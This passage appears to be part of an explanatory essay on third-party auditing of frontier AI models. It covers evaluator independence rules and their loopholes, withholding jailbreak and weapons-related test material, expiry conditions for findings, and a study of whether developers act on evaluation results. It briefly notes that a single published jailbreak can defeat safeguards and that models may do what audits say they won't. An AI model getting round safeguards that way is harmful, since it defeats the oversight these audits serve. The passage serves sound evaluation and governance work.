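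AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The forum's open letter adds that embedded evaluators should disclose how they tested, what they found, what access they had and the terms on which they worked.

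Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, which misses people who left the company last month or hope to join it. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic for METR in November 2026 was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer was "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks, but anyone who relied on the checklist would have missed them.

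The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. An auditor could do the same and also declare any pending job offers or applications.

Some test material is too sensitive for the public report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, what it is meant to reveal and which contexts the results apply to. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, it also allows them to withhold material such as weapons-related questions and details of jailbreaks. Publishing these could help attackers and spoil the test for future models.

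Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. They also want the company to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. The public version should at least indicate what kind of material is missing, so that readers don't mistake a redaction for a gap in testing. It should also state the assurance level.

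### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their conditions change. They warn that this can happen within days or weeks, so someone has to watch for changes.

Some findings last longer than others. A finding that a model can complete a network attack holds for as long as anyone has a copy of its weights. A finding that it can't lasts only until somebody finds a better method or can afford a larger budget. If the price of tokens halves in a year, an attacker with $500 can buy as many as the auditor bought for $1,000. A finding that the safeguards hold may expire soonest, since one published jailbreak can overturn it.

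A propensity finding applies to one version of the model in one kind of work, because more training, new tools or longer working sessions can change what the model tends to do. A developer that moves an agent from office tasks to server maintenance should not rely on the rate measured in office tasks.

In practice, the report can list the events that end each finding:

- The developer changes the weights, tools, system prompt or safeguards in a way that could affect the result.
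- Someone demonstrates a scaffold, training method or jailbreak that the audit did not cover.
- The benchmark's owner corrects questions that the finding relied on.
- The model does something, in use or in another test, that the finding says it can't or won't do.
- A fixed date passes.

The date is needed because the other events may go unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the checks to how fast things change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and automatically monitor things that can change daily, such as the API's behaviour.

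An expired finding may still be true. If the developer has changed only a filter, the capability results are still valid and the auditor can repeat just the safeguard tests. This is another reason to give each finding its own expiry conditions instead of setting one expiry date for the whole audit.

### Whether developers act on the findings

An audit makes a model safer only if someone responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to audits. For it, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026.

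They classified 211 of the findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly connected to the finding. Such a response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

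The 86% may include problems that developers fixed, since a quiet fix, or one announced without crediting the evaluator, would count as no response. AISI's testers often work with developers on repairs, and some of that work may never become public. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement of which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate. But customers and regulators can't rely on a repair they don't know about, so the lack of public evidence is a problem even if developers made many of the repairs.

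The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the repair.

An auditor can arrange some of this by contract, without waiting for a law. The contract can require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days, and can set aside time and money for a retest. In the public report, the auditor can then list the developer's answer and the retest result beside each finding, or state that the developer did not reply.
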